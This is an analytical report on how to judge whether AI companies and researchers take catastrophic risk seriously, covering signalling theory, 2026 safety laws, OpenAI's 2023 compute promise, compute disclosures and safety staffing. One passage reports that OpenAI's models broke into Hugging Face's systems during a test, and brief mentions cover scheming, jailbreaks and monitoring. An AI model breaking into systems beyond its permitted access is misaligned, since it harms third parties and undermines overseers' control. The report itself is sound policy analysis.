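# Signs that AI developers and academics take catastrophic risk seriously without being required to

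## What counts as a sign of seriousness, and what the law already requires

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models or ones close to them, have published policies on this risk since 2023, and some academic researchers work almost entirely on it. Almost no law required either group to do so before 2025. Outsiders can judge how much these groups care about the risk relative to speed, revenue and prestige mainly by what they did in those years and what they still do beyond what the law requires.

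That evidence is varied. Companies have promised computing power to safety research, hired safety staff, signed joint pledges, held back finished models and lobbied legislatures. Academics publish papers, write rules for their conferences, answer surveys and sign open letters. Some of these acts are expensive, some are free, and a few that used to be voluntary are now legal duties. Telling them apart takes a little theory, mostly from economics and international relations, and some knowledge of the law.

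### Signals and what they cost

A signal is an observable act or statement from which others infer what an organisation values or intends. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies this idea to AI developers. Ethics principles, press releases and agreements to independent audits all count as signals, and so do silences and acts not meant as messages.

Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not the speaker means it, so listeners learn little from it. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy describes research on online labour markets that let freelancers mark, for free, how many hours a week they could work. The marker worked at first. Eventually, 88.6% of workers had marked themselves as available for 30 hours or more, however busy they were, and they accepted invitations barely more often than workers who claimed less time.

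A costly signal is something people would seldom do unless they meant it. It can be an act, or a promise that they would lose a lot by breaking. How much the sender gives up matters less than how much more an insincere sender would have to give up. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, draws on the economist Michael Spence's 1973 argument that employers can learn from a candidate's signals because acquiring knowledge and making an effort are harder for some candidates than for others. A billion dollars spent on a safety laboratory would be poor evidence of seriousness if a company indifferent to catastrophe stood to gain just as much from spending it.

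Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They describe four kinds of costly signal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines the same four more precisely, by when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the sender does later.

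Tying hands means accepting a loss in the future if one breaks one's word. A developer that publicly commits to testing its models loses reputation only if it skips the tests. Sunk costs are incurred immediately and can't be recovered, whatever happens next; building facilities for evaluating AI models is an example. Installment costs are also incurred regardless of later conduct, but they come in the future, often as a stream of payments, as when a company maintains a system that accounts for how it uses the chips in its data centres. Reducible costs come up front, and the sender can earn some of them back depending on how it then behaves. CSET's example is investment in interpretable models, whose inner workings people can inspect. A developer that goes on to rely on such models may recoup part of the expense because faults are easier to find.

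None of the four is proof. Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs work badly as signals between states that might gain overwhelming power from AI. An aggressive state has more to gain from seeming restrained than a restrained one does, so it will willingly make the same sacrifice, wait, and break its word later. The parallel with companies is loose, but a developer that intends to race ahead also benefits from looking careful, for instance if legislators then leave it alone. Tying hands works better because it changes what the sender will want to do later, but only while the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds the gain, and the gain from a much more capable model could be enormous. Patell and Guest also point out that the standard theory treats the sender's intentions as fixed. People leave, boards change, and those who stay change their minds, so even if a sacrifice in 2019 was sound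 evidence about a company then, it may be weak evidence about that company now.

### How far one observation should move an outsider

An invented example shows why a step that requires sacrifice is stronger evidence of seriousness than a statement of concern. Suppose there are 200 AI companies, half of which take catastrophic risk seriously. If 95% of the serious companies and 80% of the others would issue a statement of concern, then 175 companies issue one, 95 of them serious. An outsider who sees a company's statement should raise the probability that the company is serious from 50% to 54%. If 40% of the serious companies and 5% of the others would take a step that requires sacrifice, then 45 companies take it, 40 of them serious, and seeing a company take it should raise the probability from 50% to 89%.

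The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the starting probability that a company is serious, *a* the share of serious companies that would give the sign and *b* the share of unserious ones that would, the new probability is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). For a given *p*, this depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is about 1.2 for the statement and 8 for the costly step. Matching one costly step would take about twelve statements, and only if they were independent of one another. Press releases from one communications department are not independent.

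If a company does not take the costly step, the probability that it is serious falls only to 39%, since most serious companies do not take it either. If it will not even issue the statement, the probability falls to 20%. Rosenstock warns that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success, so a developer can care a great deal about catastrophic risk and still not take the costly step because it thinks doing so would make it less competitive.

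When a law obliges every company to give the sign, *a* and *b* both approach 100% and the probability stays at 50%.

### Compelled, anticipatory and independent conduct

Conduct is compelled if a law requires it, anticipatory if a company does it to prepare for a law or to prevent one, and independent if neither reason applies. Compelled conduct reveals almost nothing about a company's priorities. Anticipatory conduct mostly reveals how the company judges the political climate.

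Most cases are easy to grade, but safety frameworks are harder. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model abilities would be dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, has required the largest developers to publish one since 1 January 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Suppose a developer published its first framework in November 2025. No law yet required it to, so publishing was voluntary in the narrow sense. But the company knew the deadline, and it gave up at most a few weeks of freedom by publishing early.

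The November framework anticipates a legal requirement, as lawyers recommend. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) tells developers to start on their frameworks before New York's similar law takes effect, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies consider a trial audit before Illinois requires a real one. This is good advice, so even a company with no interest in preventing catastrophe would follow it.

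Earlier documents are harder to grade. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, two years before SB 53. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 from the think tank CSIS, notes that 2023 was also the year in which OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models, the European Union hurried to fit generative AI into its AI Act, and governments met for a first AI Safety Summit. A far-sighted company could have seen a law coming, so the date alone cannot settle such a case. It helps to know whether the document committed the company to more than any bill then under discussion would have required, and whether the company kept to it once the threat of law receded, as happened at the federal level in the United States from 2025.

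The law and voluntary practice also influenced each other. In the text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice "voluntarily", though not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. According to CSIS, American states passed the bills that mirrored industry practice, while stricter ones failed. The best known of the failed bills is California's SB 1047, which would have let the state require a means of shutting models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A company that wrote a framework in 2023 may therefore have been acting out of conscience, trying to ensure that the eventual law would require little more than the company already did, or both.

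### What the law requires as of December 2026

| Law | Dates | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk summaries with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Final version signed 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents and a filed statement of ownership |
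| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; most duties from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents and a yearly independent audit |
| European Union, AI Act | Duties for the most advanced models since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Notify the Commission of such models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report incidents; secure the models |
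| China, generative AI measures | In force since 15 August 2023 | File generative AI services with the regulator; meet rules on content, algorithms and data |

The three American states' laws share a template. Their main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. The text in AGORA defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This threshold is far lower than what most people mean when they call AI a danger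 to humanity. Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use only in-house.

New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. Davis Polk lists the remaining differences, including New York's shorter reporting time and lack of whistleblower protections. Illinois adds an audit requirement. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the auditor must have access to unredacted material and say whether the developer substantially complied, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report.

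Outsiders cannot always tell who these laws cover. According to CSIS, as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI had estimates above 10^26 training operations for only three models: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The count is probably low because developers disclose little about training, not because few models qualify.

Europe's rules reach further. They apply in full from 10^25 operations and cover systemic risks including weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act itself is broadly worded, and the detail is in a Code of Practice. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice* reported that the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and that it is voluntary and offers signatories a lighter compliance burden and more legal certainty.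 Most of the relevant companies have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). Their signatures are weak evidence of independent concern, because developers must assess and reduce systemic risk whether or not they sign, and the Code is the convenient way to meet that duty.

China has no single AI law. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* describes separate regulations and mandatory standards, including the generative AI measures of 2023. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that, under these measures and an older rule on algorithms, a generative AI product needs two filings, one with the Cyberspace Administration of China's central office and one with its provincial office. Zhao, a lawyer who follows these rules, writes that the earlier ones dealt mainly with content safety,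 algorithms and data protection. Caixin Global (2025) reported that an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, effective 1 January 2026, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in it.

Chinese guidance does mention catastrophic risk. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses a framework, released in September 2025 by the country's most influential AI standards body, that shows growing concern about loss of control. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a third version followed in September 2026, and in the same month China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology. Chinese laboratories may be slower to respond to these risks. After visiting the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Alvin Wang Graylin wrote in *Reporting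 Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Testing whether a model could help to make a pathogen is therefore a better sign of seriousness in a Chinese company than screening the model's political content, because the law requires the screening and the 2023 measures were not written to demand the test.

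The United States has no federal statute of this kind. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. But a statute is a real possibility. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a draft that would place a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. While such a draft is being negotiated, anything an American developer does might be done in anticipation of a law.

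### Signs that became duties

Publishing a safety framework used to help distinguish companies that took catastrophic risk seriously. Since January 2026 it has done very little to distinguish among the developers that SB 53 covers, because the law requires it. The same is true of publishing a summary of catastrophic risks alongside a new model, reporting critical incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Independent audits of compliance will also become a weak sign in 2028. A framework published in 2023 is still as informative as it ever was about the company in 2023.

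The legal requirements also don't cover everything inside the documents. SB 53 requires developers to describe their danger thresholds but lets them choose those thresholds, so a strict one is still a sign of seriousness. It also makes outside evaluators optional and requires developers only to disclose the extent to which they used them. Drafts of both the California and New York laws required developers to use third parties, but legislators removed that requirement. None of the three state laws sets a minimum budget or headcount for safety, or requires a company to stop training a dangerous model.

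The laws now prohibit some false statements about safety. A developer in California may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and a large developer may not make one about its compliance with its own framework, though the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that breaks a published promise therefore risks legal penalties as well as its reputation. The constraint is still weak. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The European maximum is higher, at 3% of worldwide turnover, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn. New York copied the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk but, according to Davis Polk, provided no way to enforce it. Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives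 them a reason to write vaguer ones.

### Commercial motives

Even when no law applies or is likely to, a company has reasons to look careful that are unrelated to catastrophic risk. Business customers want models that do not leak their data or embarrass them. Some of the most sought-after researchers prefer employers that take safety seriously. A record of precautions is useful in court if someone sues over a harm. Warning that a model is dangerous also advertises that it is powerful. Rosenstock argues more generally that one signal can mean different things to workers, competitors, consumers and regulators.

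This rival explanation weakens a sign by raising *b*, the share of unserious companies that would give the sign anyway. In the earlier example, 40% of serious and 5% of unserious companies would take the costly step. If the step also helped to win large contracts, it would be a decent investment for every company, even at the same cost. Perhaps 30% of unserious companies would then take it, and seeing it would raise the probability of seriousness to 57% instead of 89%.

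One way to separate commercial motives from concern about catastrophe is to ask who benefits from a precaution and how soon. Filtering abusive output protects paying customers this quarter, while fewer customers would pay for research into whether a future model might deceive its developers. A lot of work falls between these two examples, which leaves room for safetywashing, the practice of presenting ordinary product or capability work as safety work. Similarly, the more of its spending on interpretable models a company can expect to recover, the less that spending shows about its concern about catastrophe.

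A company's board can also want contracts and fear disaster at once, and a precaution that pays for itself still protects people. Motives matter for predicting whether the precautions will last, because a company that takes them only for its customers will stop when the customers lose interest. A company's conduct is most informative about its motives when caution and profit conflict.

Career incentives influence academics much as law and the market influence companies. The state laws apply only to those who train models on a scale far beyond a university's budget, and most researchers have no customers. But researchers depend on funders, hiring committees and reviewers, and may write a safety paper because grant money has shifted to safety.

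## OpenAI's 2023 promise of a fifth of its computing power

Safety research and commercial work compete for compute, the industry's term for the specialised chips, and the running time on them, that companies need to train AI models and serve them to customers. A chip running a safety experiment earns nothing and does not train the next model. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), called compute the scarcest resource in AI and wrote that more of it would have brought in customers and revenue faster. By her figures, OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023 (companies often measure compute by the electrical power it needs) and annualised revenue of $2 billion. At that ratio, a fifth of the compute corresponds to about $400 million of revenue a year. This is only a crude estimate of what OpenAI seemed to be giving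 up when it promised a fifth of its compute to safety research, because a lot of compute goes into research rather than sales.

### The announcement

OpenAI made the promise on 5 July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment*, a post announcing a new research team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to follow human intentions. The Superalignment team aimed to solve this problem within four years for systems much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that such systems could cause human extinction. The team planned to build an automated researcher roughly as good at alignment as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of computing power, so the plan could not work without the chips.

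OpenAI offered "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It called the new team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute. It said the effort was in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

Even specialists overlooked the words "to date". The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, told its newsletter readers that the team had 20% of OpenAI's compute. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). A later Lawfare article called the promise far from trivial for a company whose main expense is computing power.

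No law set a minimum for safety spending, so legal compliance doesn't explain the promise. Recruitment is a better alternative explanation. In the same post, OpenAI invited machine-learning researchers to apply, including those who had never worked on alignment, and researchers like to work where there are plenty of chips. The promise could help OpenAI recruit as soon as it was announced, even if OpenAI never provided the computing power.

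### Ten months of refused requests

The team lasted less than a year. Kahn's Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) reported that the team never received anything close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and that the team's regular allocation was far below the promised level. They said researchers could request extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

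The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and stopped working at the company, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the five are right, OpenAI's leaders may have meant the promise in July and abandoned it after a power struggle, but it is hard to believe they ever meant it if the shortage was there from the beginning.

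Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that his disagreement with the leadership over priorities had reached a breaking point (CNN, 2024). OpenAI then disbanded the team and told its roughly 25 remaining members that they would move to other jobs in the company. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, described this as folding the team into broader research efforts.

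The account from Kahn's anonymous sources is fairly strong evidence, even though researchers nearly always want more chips than they get. Leike made the central complaint under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources also risked their shares or their jobs by talking, which people seldom do over a trivial grievance. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company take back vested shares from former employees who criticised it, although Altman said that it had never done so and was changing the paperwork.

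Lawfare's author thought the best explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote instead that the company would learn more about safety by rigorously testing the models it was building than by theorising about future ones. Many researchers sincerely believe this. But testing the next model also helps to sell it, so OpenAI gave up less under the new approach than under the old one.

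### What OpenAI later said it had promised

In July 2024 five US senators asked Altman in a letter whether OpenAI would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage of its compute was going to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Bloomberg reported no figure for the compute that safety researchers had received so far.

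Altman restated the commitment on X on 1 August 2024, in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. He described it as "at least 20% of the computing resources" for "safety efforts across the entire company". Altman was partly right, since OpenAI had never reserved the compute for a single team. But in 2023 the company had promised it for the alignment of superintelligence, and had listed the safety of current products as separate work. Under Altman's version, work on a filter for abusive chatbot replies would count. He also left out the words "to date", which made the promise sound larger than it was.

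In 2026, Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, reported that the Superalignment team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware. It is unclear from the summary whether this is a share of the compute secured by July 2023 or of a later, larger total. An OpenAI representative answered "That's not, like, a thing" when the New Yorker asked to speak to researchers at the company who worked on existential safety.

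### How much a fifth was worth

The difference between those totals is large. Suppose that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and that the compute available to it tripled every year. It would have promised 20 units in all, or 5 a year if it spread them evenly over four years. It would have had 100 units available in the first year, 300 in the second, 900 in the third and 2,700 in the fourth. OpenAI's compute did roughly triple each year at first, according to Friar, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025.

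One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The table shows the share of each year's compute that safety research would get under these readings and the popular one.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
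| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |

Most people thought OpenAI had promised 40 times as much as it literally did. The company could give nothing for three years and then meet the whole commitment with 0.7% of the fourth year's compute. The wording also does not rule out using its oldest chips.

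Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the literal promise. The four years run until July 2027, and other teams' work on superintelligence alignment counts towards the total. A share of 1% to 2% in the first year is well below the 5% a year that an even split would give, but it is consistent with leaving most of the compute to the end. The evidence does show that OpenAI gave very little to the team it had called its main bet, and refused when the team asked for more.

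This makes the 2023 announcement a much weaker signal than it appeared to be, because a company with no interest in superintelligence alignment could have made the same promise and faced almost the same consequences. A promise constrains a company only if outsiders can tell when the company breaks it and will then penalise it. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had broken this one, and the consequences were modest. OpenAI received some bad press and a letter from senators, and it lost researchers, but its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to over $20 billion in 2025.

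### What would have made the promise checkable

OpenAI would have needed to publish the total it was taking a fifth of, since "secured" might cover only the chips it was already using, or also those it had ordered. It would have needed a schedule, so that anyone could see after a year whether it was behind, as well as a definition of the work that qualified and an outside auditor to check the records.

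*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this could be done. A company would log every job on its chips, recording how long the job ran, on which type of chip and for whom. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, classify each job using both AI and human judgement, and estimate how much compute sat idle. It could then publish the breakdown every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research. An auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to include these disclosures first in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later in documents that carry heavier penalties for lying, such as financial reports.

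Defining safety research is the hardest part. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. This is much stricter than Altman's "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI's original plan might not have counted as safety research under this definition either, because an AI system that can do alignment research can probably also do other AI research.

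Measurement is also imprecise. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not withstand a company determined to cheat, and that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. That error hardly matters for the system's intended use, which is to verify a slowdown in which capability research might fall from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. But in their example of a company that is not slowing down, only 4% of compute goes to research that does not advance capabilities. If the error is 6% of all compute, an auditor could not tell that company from one that does no such research.

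### Proposed yardsticks

People need a benchmark to judge even a perfectly audited percentage. In the best-known proposal, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. That is a share of research spending, so it cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's fifth of secured compute.

Newer proposals are mostly about compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group, wants minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that companies give safety a quarter of their compute once their models score 205 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The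 quarter is based on nuclear power, where ptd estimates that safety makes up at least 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. The post attracted little support and the analogy is loose, but the trigger gives at least a rough indication of when the commitment would take effect.

These percentages are largely matters of judgement. Gan, an economist, tries to derive the best allocation from a model in which a developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the baseline case, a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and moving compute from customers to safety research cuts this to 51%. A starting risk of 25% falls to 14%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, so they are weak evidence of the actual risk.

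Gan also finds that safety research that draws on customers' compute should come early relative to customers' own use, whereas OpenAI's wording let the company leave it until last. Among the fixed shares Gan tested, committing to one before knowing how well safety research works sacrifices little, unless the research also advances capabilities. If that is right, uncertainty about the research is not a good reason to avoid a firm promise.

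### What companies disclose in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development compute excludes the chips that serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, where research takes 68% of all compute, 6% of research compute is about 4% of the whole.

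The figure is unflattering, which is a reason to take it seriously, because a company concerned only with its image would have little to gain from publishing it. It also gives outsiders a baseline for judging Anthropic later. But it covers a single week, and Anthropic made the estimate itself. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal data so they can monitor such figures. Until those evaluators report, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's own estimate.

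In August 2026, OpenAI gave a figure for the compute used by new monitoring of its riskiest work, which it introduced after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting company, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the monitoring adds about a fifth to the compute used by the work it covers, and that OpenAI does not intend to charge customers for it. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 promise and applies only to the monitored work, not to OpenAI's total compute. If the monitoring covered a tenth of OpenAI's compute, it would add 2% to the total. The expense is probably real, but after the break-in OpenAI had urgent legal and commercial reasons to monitor its models.

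Comparisons between companies don't help much yet. In the Future of Life Institute's recurring *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside experts grade nine AI companies on 37 indicators, but none of these measures the share of compute or money that a company devotes to safety.

OpenAI's largest promises are now of money, and they come from its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation has initially committed $25 billion to two programmes, one on curing diseases and the other on "AI resilience", which it describes as practical technical solutions for increasing AI's benefits and reducing its risks. Fortune (2026) reported that Wojciech Zaremba, another OpenAI co-founder, became head of AI resilience in March 2026. The $25 billion covers both programmes, so it does not show how much will go to resilience, let alone to catastrophic risk.

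OpenAI has also described the first instalment in two ways. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey, it wrote that the Foundation would invest at least the first $1 billion of the $25 billion within a year, with AI resilience as a core focus. But in the Foundation's March 2026 update, which OpenAI published, the $1 billion is for four areas: life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. Only part of it counts towards the $25 billion. Resilience is also a broad category. In its survey answer, OpenAI includes independent testing, basic safety research and work on industry standards, and for the standards work it links to an institute for young people's safety with AI.

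Grants to outside groups are easier to check than compute, since the recipients know what they received. In December 2025, the OpenAI Foundation awarded a first wave of $40.5 million to 208 community organisations across the United States, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. A second wave added $9.5 million, and the Foundation has committed another $50 million to the fund for 2026. The money is meant to strengthen local communities and widen access to AI's benefits, so it is not evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

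## How many people the AI companies employ on safety

Safety staff, the employees whose main work is reducing harm from AI, should be easier to count than chips because they have names, job titles and often public profiles. Their number is also a reasonable sign of a company's priorities. Few researchers can do this work, and a company that assigns one to alignment gives up what that person would have added to its next model. The company also has to keep paying the salary every year.

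Some safety employees do work that the law now requires, such as reporting incidents to California. Hiring people for that work shows little about how seriously a company takes catastrophic risk.

### The 3.4% estimate

The best-known count comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (March 2026) wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the figures behind this a rough estimate. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

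Mentat objects that Olson disclosed no counting method and did not define a safety role, which could cover jobs as different as alignment research, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), content moderation and policy. The average also doesn't show the large differences between companies. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three, but gives no source for either figure. If both are right and count the same roles as Olson did, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had about 170 safety staff between them.

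Even the total number of employees is uncertain. Olson published *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* in February 2026. A month later, Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight*, a blog post about Olson's column, put Anthropic at about 1,500 employees and OpenAI at about 4,500. A team of 60 would be 3% of Anthropic's staff by Olson's figure and 4% by the blog post's.

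The companies have also grown fast. The Information reported in 2023 that OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic 300. OpenAI's workforce has since grown almost sixfold, so its safety staff could have tripled while their share of the company halved.

### How definitions change the share

The number of people a company employs on safety depends heavily on what counts as safety work. A hypothetical company with 4,000 employees might have 800 researchers, 100 of whom work on technical safety. Another 60 employees might work on policy, 140 on security and 200 on content moderation.

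| Who counts as safety staff | Compared with | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers | All employees | 100 of 4,000 | 2.5% |
| Those researchers and policy staff | All employees | 160 of 4,000 | 4% |
| Those researchers, policy and security staff | All employees | 300 of 4,000 | 7.5% |
| Those researchers, policy, security and moderation staff | All employees | 500 of 4,000 | 12.5% |
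| Technical safety researchers | Research staff | 100 of 800 | 12.5% |

The company could truthfully publish any of these figures. The narrowest definition is usually the best guide to concern about catastrophic risk, because broader ones can include moderators, who mostly protect customers from today's harms. Security staff are harder to classify, because those who stop thieves from copying a powerful model reduce catastrophic risk, while those who look after office laptops mostly don't.

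Whether to count safety researchers as a share of all researchers or of all employees depends on the question. Their share of researchers shows how a company divides its scarcest talent. When the company hires salespeople, safety researchers become a smaller share of all employees, which makes the company look less careful even if nothing has changed in its research.

The same choices could change Olson's figure a lot. If all 373 people were researchers, and a quarter of the 11,000 employees did research, safety would make up about 14% of research staff. If only a third of the 373 worked on catastrophic risk, they would be about 1% of all employees. The 3.4% is good evidence that safety staff are a small minority, but it isn't enough to tell whether the companies neglect catastrophic risk in their research.

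### What the companies answered when asked

In the survey for its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to name each team focused primarily on technical safety research and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. It also asked for the approximate number of full-time technical staff, with each person counted once.

Five of the nine companies in the index returned the survey. OpenAI named two leaders, Johannes Heidecke and Mia Glaese, and listed eight subteams and projects, including one on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Anthropic named teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and testing for dangerous abilities. Meta named a team for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, and another for AI security. Google DeepMind left the question about safety staff blank. None of these four companies said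 how many people it employs on safety.

The Chinese company Z.ai gave the survey's only headcount, "10+". It described its team's work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), so the figure is not a count of people researching catastrophic risk.

The four companies that gave no number must know roughly how many people they employ on safety. They may have wanted to hide the size of their teams from rivals, or to avoid arguments about whom to count. But a company with an impressive number would have had a good reason to publish it, so their silence is slight evidence that the numbers are unimpressive. It doesn't help outsiders rank the four against each other, since none of them gave a number.

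The little evidence available about xAI all suggests that it employs few safety researchers, if any. The company did not return the survey, and the Institute reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. The Institute based that judgement on public material, so it does not prove that xAI has no safety researchers, and it is consistent with Mentat's figure of two or three.

### The field outside the companies

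According to a September 2025 tally of the whole field, about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on related policy, research and advocacy, compared with estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022. The 2025 total of 1,100 includes some staff at Olson's four companies and is equal to a tenth of those companies' combined workforce.

The tally counts 40 technical safety workers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The total of 85 is less than a quarter of Olson's 373. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in definition, because six months of hiring and the addition of xAI can hardly explain it. The compiler of the tally included only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and guessed their size from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. One reader thought Google DeepMind had more than 40.

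The tally probably undercounts the field. It covers only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses many academics who do similar work under another name. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the estimates for earlier years, and inferred that the true current number might be 50% to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people in technical work. The tally also has smaller errors in the other direction. It lists one organisation twice, and a researcher at a centre credited with 25 workers thought only about a quarter of them did relevant work.

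Its growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff is less reliable than its total. The compiler assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. This makes the early field look too big and its later growth look too slow.

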